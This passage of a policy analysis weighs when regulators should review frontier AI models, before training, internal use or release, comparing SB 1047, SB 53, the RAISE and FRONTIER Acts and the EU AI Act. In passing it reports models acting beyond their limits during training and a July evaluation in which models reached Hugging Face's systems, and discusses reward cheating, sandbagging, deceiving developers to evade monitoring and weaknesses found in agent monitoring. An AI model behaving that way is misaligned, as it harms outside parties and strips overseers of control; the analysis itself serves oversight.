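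The September incident is the clearest evidence that a model can act outside its limits while still in training. The July breach took place during an evaluation, so it supports review before release more than review before training. Neither incident gives much reason to worry about what a model might do during pre-training, when it predicts text and takes no actions. The main risk at that stage is that someone steals the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model may use tools, run code and look for unexpected ways to score well. The evidence therefore supports requiring review just before reinforcement learning more than before pre-training.

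OpenAI made both stops itself, with full access to its own records, so a regulator's power to halt training would be of limited use unless developers had to report incidents.

### Conditions and checkpoints

A review that starts before training can continue during it. The regulator could accept the training plan on conditions and then look at results as training proceeds. The conditions might require the developer to keep the cluster off the internet, protect the weights to a stated standard and test checkpoints at agreed stages. If a test showed a dangerous ability, the developer would stop training until it had safeguards for that ability. Since developers save checkpoints anyway, they could usually resume from the last one instead of starting again.

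Developers already do some of this voluntarily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares three leading companies' policies. The policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after release, and they set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's original policy was unusually specific about timing. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it called for tests at least every time effective training compute (a measure that also accounts for better training methods) doubled. Before each test, staff would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, because a raw checkpoint may do badly on a test that it could pass after a little more training.

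Testing at each doubling of compute spaces the tests unevenly. In the illustrative run, a developer would test at a quarter of the total compute, at half and at the end, on about days 7, 14 and 29. There would be no test between days 14 and 29, when the model is most capable. This is reasonable if abilities improve smoothly with each doubling, but Pachocki's account suggests that some appear over a narrow range of loss. A regulator could add a test whenever the loss fell below that of any earlier model, or require one every week.

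Companies' rules can also become stricter when tests find a particular ability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. But OpenAI did not determine that Astra might be Critical until August 7, 2026, when the model already existed, and it extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after that. A law with the same structure would have to require some safeguards from the start, because the developer may not discover that it needed them until the model already exists.

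The physical conditions of a training run are the easiest to agree in advance, because they don't require a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access. The company now runs models in restricted software environments on isolated virtual machines, inside a cluster cut off from the internet, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. An inspector could check the environments, virtual machines and cluster before a run, and ask for the results of those searches during it.

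### Laws and proposals so far

The United States briefly had a reporting requirement that covered planned training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful general-purpose models. Its interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. The illustrative cluster would reach the lower threshold in about 42 minutes, so notice for such a model would be useful only if it came before the run started. The order did not give the government power to delay a run. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

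California's vetoed SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have gone further. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down promptly both the training and every copy it controlled;
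- adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown;
- make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol;
- publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's attorney general, who could demand the full version.

SB 1047 did not require the developer to wait for a reply, or to assess before training whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The developer had to make that assessment before using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, or making it available to others. The bill thus placed security and planning duties before training and left the assessment of capabilities until there was a model to assess, which fits the evidence on predictability well.

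The bill's cost test would have made coverage less predictable. The illustrative run uses about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million and be covered, but at $1 it would cost $69 million and not be covered. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Outsiders would have had one way to notice a run, because the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

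The EU AI Act still requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, normally 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, training takes so much planning that a developer can know this before training is complete. But the rule doesn't require the developer to delay training. If a developer settled its plans and began the illustrative run on the same day, the notice could lawfully arrive on day 14, when the model was half trained. The rule lets the Commission know which models exist, but it doesn't ensure notice early enough to review a run before it starts.

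Other current legal duties have had a modest effect on training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, applies its risk process to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposed phasing in stricter duties in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. At first, companies would only notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment with evidence of expected capabilities, details of security and plans for testing, which outside assessors could examine. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield also suggested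 making access to advanced chips depend on compliance, which would make the rule enforceable before any run began.

This gradual approach would let a regulator learn from early notices before making decisions it might get wrong. But Belfield assumed that only a few companies could carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That assumption may still be roughly right for pre-training but is less plausible for reinforcement learning, because a developer can start several such runs from one base model. A regulator that had to approve each of them would need far more staff.

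Belfield's risk assessment could take the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear operators, for example, have to produce them. The idea of using one before a model is finished dates back to at least 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* covered decisions to develop a system, including training and fine-tuning it, as well as decisions to deploy it.

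OpenAI adopted a version of this in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, though the company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

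The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should clean their training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with limits that block further progress. They should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

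OpenAI's choice of timing largely answers the objection that nothing exists to examine, because by the time reinforcement learning begins the developer has a base model to test, as well as recent checkpoints if a run is already under way. The harmful behaviour that worries OpenAI is also more likely at this stage. However, someone could already have stolen the weights, so security needs checking earlier. The larger weakness is that OpenAI would be reviewing its own work. It has since introduced safety cases and required an internal safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves to outside users, but it can change these company rules.

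In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, putting risk assessments first among five principles for a law. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, reports that companies would have to make these assessments before training powerful models as well as before deploying them. The law would also stop companies from training increasingly capable models unless they met matching safety standards. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Two of the companies that a training trigger would affect most now accept some form of it in principle, though neither has said how long a regulator should have for the review.

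Some critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Review before training could enforce such a ban only if someone could predict which runs would produce such a system, and the evidence on loss suggests that nobody can do so reliably.

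### False alarms, idle chips and disclosed plans

A compute threshold will cover many runs that would have produced harmless models. If a regulator blocks one of them before it starts, nobody will find out that the decision was wrong, because there will be no model to test. If the regulator instead allows a run that produces a dangerous model, tests at the first checkpoint can reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to refuse runs before training only for faults that an inspector can see, such as poor security, and to make decisions about capabilities during the run.

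Monitoring during training also produces false alarms. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. That is a substantial expense, but pausing the affected activity is far less disruptive than a review that holds up the whole run.

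The initial 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would last about as long as the illustrative run. At the same assumed $2 per chip-hour, leaving all 100,000 chips idle for that time would cost $144 million, slightly more than the training. The cost would usually be lower, because a developer that knows its plans can file a month early and use waiting chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. OpenAI carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. But a developer that changes its plans late can't file early, and restarting the review after every change would be expensive.

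Delay also weakens a company's position against rivals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and the 90 days in S. 5616 would be more than twice that. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A legal duty would spread the burden across every developer it covered, but not to those abroad. Belfield argued that sharing a risk assessment would add little to the planning companies already do. That is plausible if companies only have to give notice, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's experience suggests that it is wrong if they face a long wait.

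Finally, a notice that discloses the size and date of a run would give a rival a good idea of when the next model will arrive and how capable it may be. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. SB 1047 would have allowed developers to remove trade secrets from the published protocol, and it exempted the attorney general's copies from public records requests. Similar confidentiality rules for notices would protect companies from most of their competitors. But they would also create a government store of the industry's training plans and security arrangements, which the regulator would have to guard about as carefully as developers guard their weights.

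## Should review come before a developer uses a model internally?

Developers usually use a new model internally well before customers see it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 spent about six months in internal use and testing before its launch. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. A law that starts review at release doesn't cover this earlier internal use, and it never covers a model that the company doesn't release.

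An earlier trigger could cover both, but the law would have to say when internal use begins.

### Fewer safeguards and wider permissions

Delaney and colleagues describe two ways that the weaker safeguards and wider permissions of internal models can lead to harm. The model may take harmful actions on its own initiative, or an employee may misuse or steal it. Either could result in a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, a copy of the weights outside the company's control, or sabotage of the company's own research. A model that helps produce training data or safety tests could corrupt them, and the damage might pass into later models before anyone noticed.

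It is hard to establish how much research models already do, because nearly all the figures come from the developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Even if that is accurate, research may not have become four times faster, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Anthropic also said its staff used the model widely during the later stages of the model's development. OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex versions. These companies choose what to measure and have commercial reasons to sound impressive, but their statements all suggest that current models contribute substantially to building the next ones.

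Kwon and Casper argue that the public has a stake in internal use even if every released model is safe, because a company's use of its best model in research affects what it will release next and how soon, and no outsider can examine those choices.

A developer has more control over a model during internal use than after release. It knows who the users are and can log everything they do and withdraw access at once. But its controls may have faults that its staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was one tester at one company, and the result doesn't show that a model would have found or exploited the same faults, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on a developer's description of its safeguards.

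### "Extensive" internal use in California and New York

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules: the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Risk Evaluation Act pending in the Senate (S. 2938). They found three gaps. It is unclear whether or when the rules cover internal use, assessments happen at fixed moments although internal models keep changing, and regulators have few ways to learn that a model exists. Kwon and Casper based these findings on the wording of the rules and did not identify a company that had exploited a gap. It was too early to expect one, since SB 53 took effect only that month (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

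SB 53 and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treat internal use in almost the same way. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due only at release. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards as part of "the decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

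Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs, the computing power it uses or how far the company depends on its work. In practice, each developer can choose a meaning when it writes its framework. Delaney and colleagues note that the two laws set no minimum standard for the plan, although a company must follow whatever it has written. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a specific threshold, such as "more than 50 employees", would be much easier to break than a framework that repeated the statute.

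California may still be able to narrow the phrase. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists the amount of detail in these frameworks among the choices the state has yet to make.

The two laws also require a confidential summary of the risks of internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Read literally, the New York text requires a summary of "any assessment" of those risks, so the company need not carry out a new one each quarter. A model could also become public before the regulator receives a scheduled summary that covers it. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 42 days before announcing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and that period is equally likely to start on any day of a 91-day quarter. The chance that no summary falls due during the period is (91 − 42) ÷ 91, or about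 54 percent.

Even a well-timed summary may soon be out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then updates daily in February with further training and new tools. By March the model could be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would have had nothing to disclose. The regulator would then receive a summary without the test results it was based on.

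### Federal bills and the EU rule

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, drops the vague word "extensively" and would require a large developer's framework to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model". The bill still leaves open whether an engineer who tries a checkpoint for an afternoon has "utilized" it.

The bill has stronger provisions for use that has already begun. Outside assessors would have to examine the risks of both internal use and release at very large developers (those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years). The assessors could see unredacted records and question staff. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict internal use that posed an imminent catastrophic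 risk, and could limit the order to particular users or purposes, or to use without particular safeguards. A developer could still start using a model internally without waiting for anyone outside the company.

The Risk Evaluation Act nominally covers internal use but would be hard to enforce there. As Kwon and Casper read the bill, a company that builds a sufficiently large model for its own research would probably have to join the Energy Department's evaluation programme. But the bill bans only non-compliant deployment, which it defines as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that never released its model could ignore the programme for years, and officials would be unlikely to find out unless an employee told them.

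The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a model is placed on the market. The Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and a company puts a system into service when, among other things, it supplies the system "for own use". Kwon and Casper connect the two through Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble. Under this recital, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Internal use normally involves connecting the model to tools and company software, so they conclude that most models in real internal use are covered.

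That argument is plausible but open to dispute. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, though it adds that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. A company that used its model only at its American offices could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments that the Act covers internal use but calls the question open. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

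Coverage might give European officials little to review. The Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model when a company places it on the market. If a model stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect officials to see mainly the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

New York has gone furthest in showing a regulator which companies to examine. Large developers must file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. SB 53 has no such register, though it protects employees who work on serious risks if they report their concerns. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. A register and protected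 employees would work well together, because the register identifies the companies and employees know which models those companies are running internally. In Kwon and Casper's comparison, no jurisdiction has both.

### When does internal use start?

Kwon and Casper observe that a developer may go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day with "no single triggering moment". An engineer might ask an unfinished model to explain a bug. Two weeks later, her team is using it to draft code. Someone then lets it submit changes directly, and by the end of the month it is running experiments overnight. No one has launched the model, and each step could be described as a test of its capabilities.

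California's vetoed SB 1047 distinguished using a model from testing it by the purpose of the activity. But one task can serve both purposes. For example, fixing a real bug is useful work and also a good test of the model. A law could instead tie review to a more concrete event. The table compares four candidates.

| Possible start of internal use | Records that would show it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
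| First use outside the evaluation team | Accounts and access logs | An auditor with the logs; employees who see the model in use |
| First write access to production code | Permission settings and the history of code changes | An auditor; engineers who work on the same code |
| First autonomous run beyond a set length | Job logs showing running time and human input | An auditor; a cloud provider could confirm the running time only |
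| A set share of research work | Task records and the company's method of counting | Someone with both the records and the method |

First use outside the evaluation team is the earliest of these and probably the easiest to date, because somebody has to give the new users access. OpenAI draws a similar line by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use. A developer could try to avoid review by calling everyone an evaluator. If 500 engineers "evaluate" a model by doing their normal jobs with it, the law should treat that as use. SB 1047's purpose test would help, but an auditor would then have to examine what people did with the output as well as who had an account.

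Starting review when a model gets write access to production code, the code that runs a company's live systems, would target the risk of sabotage more directly, but this trigger is too narrow on its own. A model can produce training data or grade another model without touching production code, and an engineer can copy its suggestions in by hand. Charnock and colleagues offer a better list in their definition of "privileged tasks", which includes AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition also covers models that the public can already use, which makes sense because a released model becomes more dangerous when a company gives it access to the company's training systems.

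A precise limit on autonomous running time could still miss a lot of autonomous work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A law could set the limit at eight hours, for example, but 1,000 agents that each stopped after seven hours would do 7,000 hours of work without exceeding it. A person could also keep an agent under the limit by clicking "continue" every few hours without reading anything.

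Kwon and Casper suggest a different mechanical limit, on the total computing used to run the model. Developers could not avoid that limit by splitting the work into shorter runs, but the limit may not track risk. Summarising every meeting in a large company could use more computing than running one agent with an administrator's password, even though the agent might pose a greater risk.

The share of research work that AI performs may be the best measure of how much internal use matters, but it would make a poor trigger for review. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that even software tasks are hard to count. Someone has to decide how to weight a large task against a small one, and how much human help a model can have before its work no longer counts as autonomous. A company may also divide the work among several models, so reaching 25 percent would not show which of them needed review. Some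 of the other measures they propose, such as spending on running models compared with researchers' salaries, are easier to audit. Quarterly summaries of these could help a regulator decide which developers to watch most closely.

The most workable rule would probably combine the first two candidates and require the developer to create the event itself by issuing a dated authorisation. A named executive would have to sign it and notify the regulator before anyone outside the evaluation team used the model for work or the model received permission to perform a privileged task. Using the model without this authorisation would be the violation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already assume that a company makes a "decision" to use a model extensively, so the rule would mainly require the company to record that decision and make it earlier. Lawyers would then have less reason to argue about when a gradual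 process had gone far enough, because access logs or a single employee's testimony could show whether anyone used the model before the date on the document.

### Testing and the Hugging Face breach

Several of these definitions would not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If evaluation does not count as internal use, a review due before internal use might have come too late.

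Under most of the legal texts, a test before release probably isn't internal use. SB 1047 expressly excluded evaluation. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act do not treat even an outside evaluator's access as deployment, and "use it extensively internally" more naturally describes work than testing. But for anyone harmed by a run, its purpose matters less than what the model is able to do. In July the models could reach another company's systems, the kind of access that makes internal use dangerous. Kwon and Casper consider rules based on what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or operates with reduced safeguards. Such a rule could cover some tests. And if OpenAI's researchers were already relying on the research model for other work, a review would have been due before the evaluation anyway.

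If every test counted as internal use, review would have to come before the tests whose results it depends on. It would be better to review containment and capability separately. Before any test in which a model can act through software tools, the developer would have to show that the test environment is sealed, that someone is monitoring the test and that staff can stop it quickly. The developer could show this without knowing what the model can do, and an inspector could examine much the same things as before a training run. The review of the model's abilities and safeguards would follow once the test results were available, before anyone used the model for work.

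Reporting duties could at least reveal such incidents, though the state laws define them narrowly. Under the RAISE Act, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also count, unless it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The FRONTIER Act does not require injury for loss of control, so a break-in like the one in July would be much more likely to qualify. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

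### Research, secrecy and the number of reviews

Review before internal use would interfere with research more than review before release would. Researchers create many versions of a model and soon abandon most of them, and safety researchers sometimes need versions with the safeguards removed or with a deliberate flaw to study. Kwon and Casper accept that a rule covering too much of this work could discourage useful experiments. The EU AI Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this exemption as covering a model built for a safety experiment, but not the use of AI to speed up commercial development. An American law could make the same distinction, though an AI company could describe much of its work as science.

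Secrecy is a stronger objection to review before internal use than to review before sale. A notice of internal use, like a notice of a training run, could alert rivals to a new model, and a description of how the company uses it could give them ideas. Charnock and colleagues add that if a developer disclosed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel pressure to make the same shift. Details of safeguards could also help a person, or a misbehaving model with access to the report, evade them.

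Most of these problems have familiar solutions. The company can publish a general summary and give the details to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use that information as a guide. New York limits which officials may see the reports on internal use and exempts them from public records requests. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, with access to monitoring data as it comes in. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't protect a developer from a regulator who finds its practices worrying. This is a real disadvantage for the company but a poor objection to review, which is partly meant to find such practices.

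The number of reviews may be the most serious practical difficulty. Suppose a developer runs five versions of a model internally and changes each one weekly. A rule requiring a review of every change would lead to 5 × 52 = 260 reviews a year for that developer alone.

Delaney and colleagues propose a three-step test that would reduce this number sharply. The developer first asks whether a system poses more risk than any model it has already released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or learned in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. A new tool or bug fix would not normally be enough. If the system does pose more risk, the developer asks whether its existing safety case still holds. The safety case has to address whether the model or an insider has the ability, inclination and opportunity to cause harm. If any of these has increased, or no safety case exists,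 the developer sends the regulator a new or updated one within 14 days. Otherwise it files a routine report every three months, partly to catch small changes that have added up. Only the most dangerous system in use would need to be covered in full. A developer that introduced three substantially riskier models in a year would submit about three new safety cases and four routine reports.

This is a sensible way to allocate limited attention, but allowing 14 days for a report is a weakness if the aim is to review a model before it is used. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before its announcement, so a report on the fourteenth day would have come a third of the way through that period. The test also lets the developer judge whether its own safety case still holds. A law could keep the three steps but require the safety case before work begins, and allow later reports only for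 changes to a system already in use.

The developer would then need to complete the review quickly. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before internal use, including checks for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. One day is very little time to find a subtle problem. But the 30 days in the American AI Security Act would have taken up most of the six weeks before the announcement. A short company review would cause far less delay, but outsiders would learn the results only if the law required the company to share them before it started using the model.

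## Should review come before public release?

Most laws and bills on frontier models start review at release, partly because a developer can't hide a release. Customers, rivals and journalists will notice if a developer launches a model without filing the required report.

A reviewer with a nearly finished model can also test how much more harm someone could do with it than without it, which nobody could test on a training plan. S. 5616, the lapsed U.S. Senate bill, would have based its tests on that comparison. Officials would have set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model. The tests would then have assessed how far the model's output raised the risk above that baseline.

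Legislators are also used to regulating products this way. An American drug company can study a new medicine for years but can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. This precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the company also has to file with the agency before it first tests the drug on people.

### Reports, waiting periods and bans

Rules that apply at release differ a great deal in what they demand of the developer.

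| Law or proposal | Event | Time for review | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act | Making a new model available to a third party | None | The developer publishes a report before or at release |
| EU Code of Practice | Placing a model on the EU market | None | The developer gives the European Commission a report on the model |
| Executive Order 14409 | Planned release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days | None, because taking part is voluntary |
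| American AI Security Act | First release, or release after a substantial modification | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The developer generally has to follow the National Security Agency's recommendations |
| S. 5616 | Notice that a developer wants to give outsiders access | 90 days | An under secretary can prohibit release |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment in interstate or foreign commerce | None set in the ban | Nobody may deploy without taking part in the evaluation programme |

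The lightest duty is to publish a report. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the report to cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, each assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared an earlier draft by the same sponsors with the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found that the reporting duties largely matched. The federal text requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer could publish it at launch, leaving outsiders no chance to read the assessment and object beforehand.

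The American AI Security Act would make the developer wait for a government review before release. According to MeriTalk, the National Security Agency (NSA) would receive the model along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. This is more flexible than simply approving or rejecting the model, because if the only problem is that users can easily get round one safeguard, the NSA can ask the developer to fix it.

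S. 5616 would have allowed 90 days, three times as long, for a review that was in some ways easier. The developer would have run the government's tests itself, and officials would have graded the results against a standard rubric, though they could have asked for more material. They might have needed some of that time to consult the eight agencies named in the bill. If a developer knowingly released a prohibited model, those responsible would have faced up to ten years in prison.

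The Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), a bill pending in the U.S. Senate, would ban a developer from deploying a model unless it takes part in the Energy Department's programme and hands over material on request. The ban does not depend on the test results, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and still release the model. But the ban has no time limit, so officials could delay a launch indefinitely by continuing to ask for more material.

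The FRONTIER Act's minimum fine of $1 million a day probably would not hurt the largest companies, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says it would. A developer that just met the Act's threshold for "very large" developers, $5 billion in revenue over three years, would take in about $4.6 million a day, more than four times the minimum fine. The leading companies take in far more. A court could impose a larger fine, but the bill does not require it to.

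### When the reviewer runs out of time

A law with a review period also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could go ahead. S. 5616 had no such rule, and it did not expressly require the developer to wait at all. The developer had to test the model and notify the under secretary, who "may" then start a review. The bill's prohibition applied only to models that the under secretary had already banned. Read literally, the bill would have allowed a company to release a model the day after giving notice. The Commerce Department could probably have fixed this with regulations on timing, which the bill allowed but did not require.

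Two reviews under S. 5616 could have extended a ban to 190 days. Officials had 90 days for the first review and five more to announce the result. A rejected developer could ask for a second review, which could take another 95 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to decide.

American product laws differ on whether a company may proceed if the regulator has not responded by the deadline. A drug company can begin human trials 30 days after filing its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval, even if the decision is late. Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted by the end of the review period. Congress then amended the law so that the agency must make a finding first.

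For AI, the best rule probably depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If the model runs only on the developer's machines, a reviewer who finds a problem a week late can still have access withdrawn, so allowing release by default is tolerable. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a late finding can't undo the release, so the law should require explicit approval first.

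Release by default gives the agency a strong reason to finish on time, and it protects developers from delays if Congress fails to staff the office. But it also gives developers a reason to answer questions slowly, so a law could pause the review period while the reviewer waits for an answer. Officials could also cause delays under S. 5616, because its 90 days began only when the under secretary accepted the developer's notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. A fairer rule would give officials a few days to say what is missing from the notice and start the review period automatically if they said nothing.

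### Access that widens in stages

Developers rarely release a model to everyone at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a rollout that began on September 3 with a limited set of organisations and would extend to paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to risk, since the smallest group had the most dangerous version.

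Legal definitions differ on when this process starts. The FRONTIER Act exempts access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating a model, so access for outside testers would not count, but access for the organisations that received Astra on September 3 probably would. S. 5616 had no such exemption, so a developer would apparently have had to notify the government before letting an independent laboratory test its model. This would have discouraged the kind of testing the bill was meant to promote.

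A developer could stretch the FRONTIER Act's exemption, which depends on whether evaluation is the "primary purpose." Suppose a company gives 40 banks an early version of a model and asks for feedback. Banks that follow a test plan and report what they find are evaluating the model, but banks that use it to repair their own software and send the developer an occasional comment are customers. Many previews involve some of both, and the developer gets to decide which matters more. A written test plan with an end date would be easier to check than the developer's motives.

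The FRONTIER Act has a useful rule for secret previews. If customers have agreed to confidentiality for security or national security reasons, the developer can delay publishing its report until it releases the model without those restrictions, but it must send the report to the government by the time the preview starts. Officials would therefore know about an early-access programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing from the beginning, even if the public did not.

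Executive Order 14409 also ties government access to the preview. Under its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Summaries often describe these 30 days incorrectly as a window before public release. The order does not define the partners or provide for a second review when access widens from them to the public.

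If Astra had needed a 30-day review before its first outside customers could use it, the review would have had to start by August 4, three days before OpenAI determined that the model might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. The reviewers would have been working on that question at about the same time as OpenAI, which is a good argument for the timing. But they would have started before OpenAI had classified the model's most important risk, and they might well have needed the 30-day extension.

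Repeating a full 30-day review for selected customers, paying subscribers and free users would take 90 days, which would be excessive. A better design would require notice and a quick security check before the first preview, then let the full review run while selected customers use the model, with a decision due before general access. The reviewer could learn from the preview, and software companies could start fixing the flaws that the model found. Under this design, Astra's preview would have lasted longer, because paid access could not have opened until about October 3. The quick check would also have to cover any version with reduced safeguards, since the earliest users get those versions. This design leaves open whether a later change to the safeguards needs a fresh review.

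### Review periods and the 2026 release calendar

The executive order's 30-day period seems to have come more from bargaining than from any estimate of how long testing takes. Two sources cited by KION, a California broadcaster, said that when the draft still allowed 90 days, some of the companies involved preferred a shorter period, such as 14. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, also mentions the push for 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing one unnamed source, credits the shorter window to David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser who was the president's AI chief until March.

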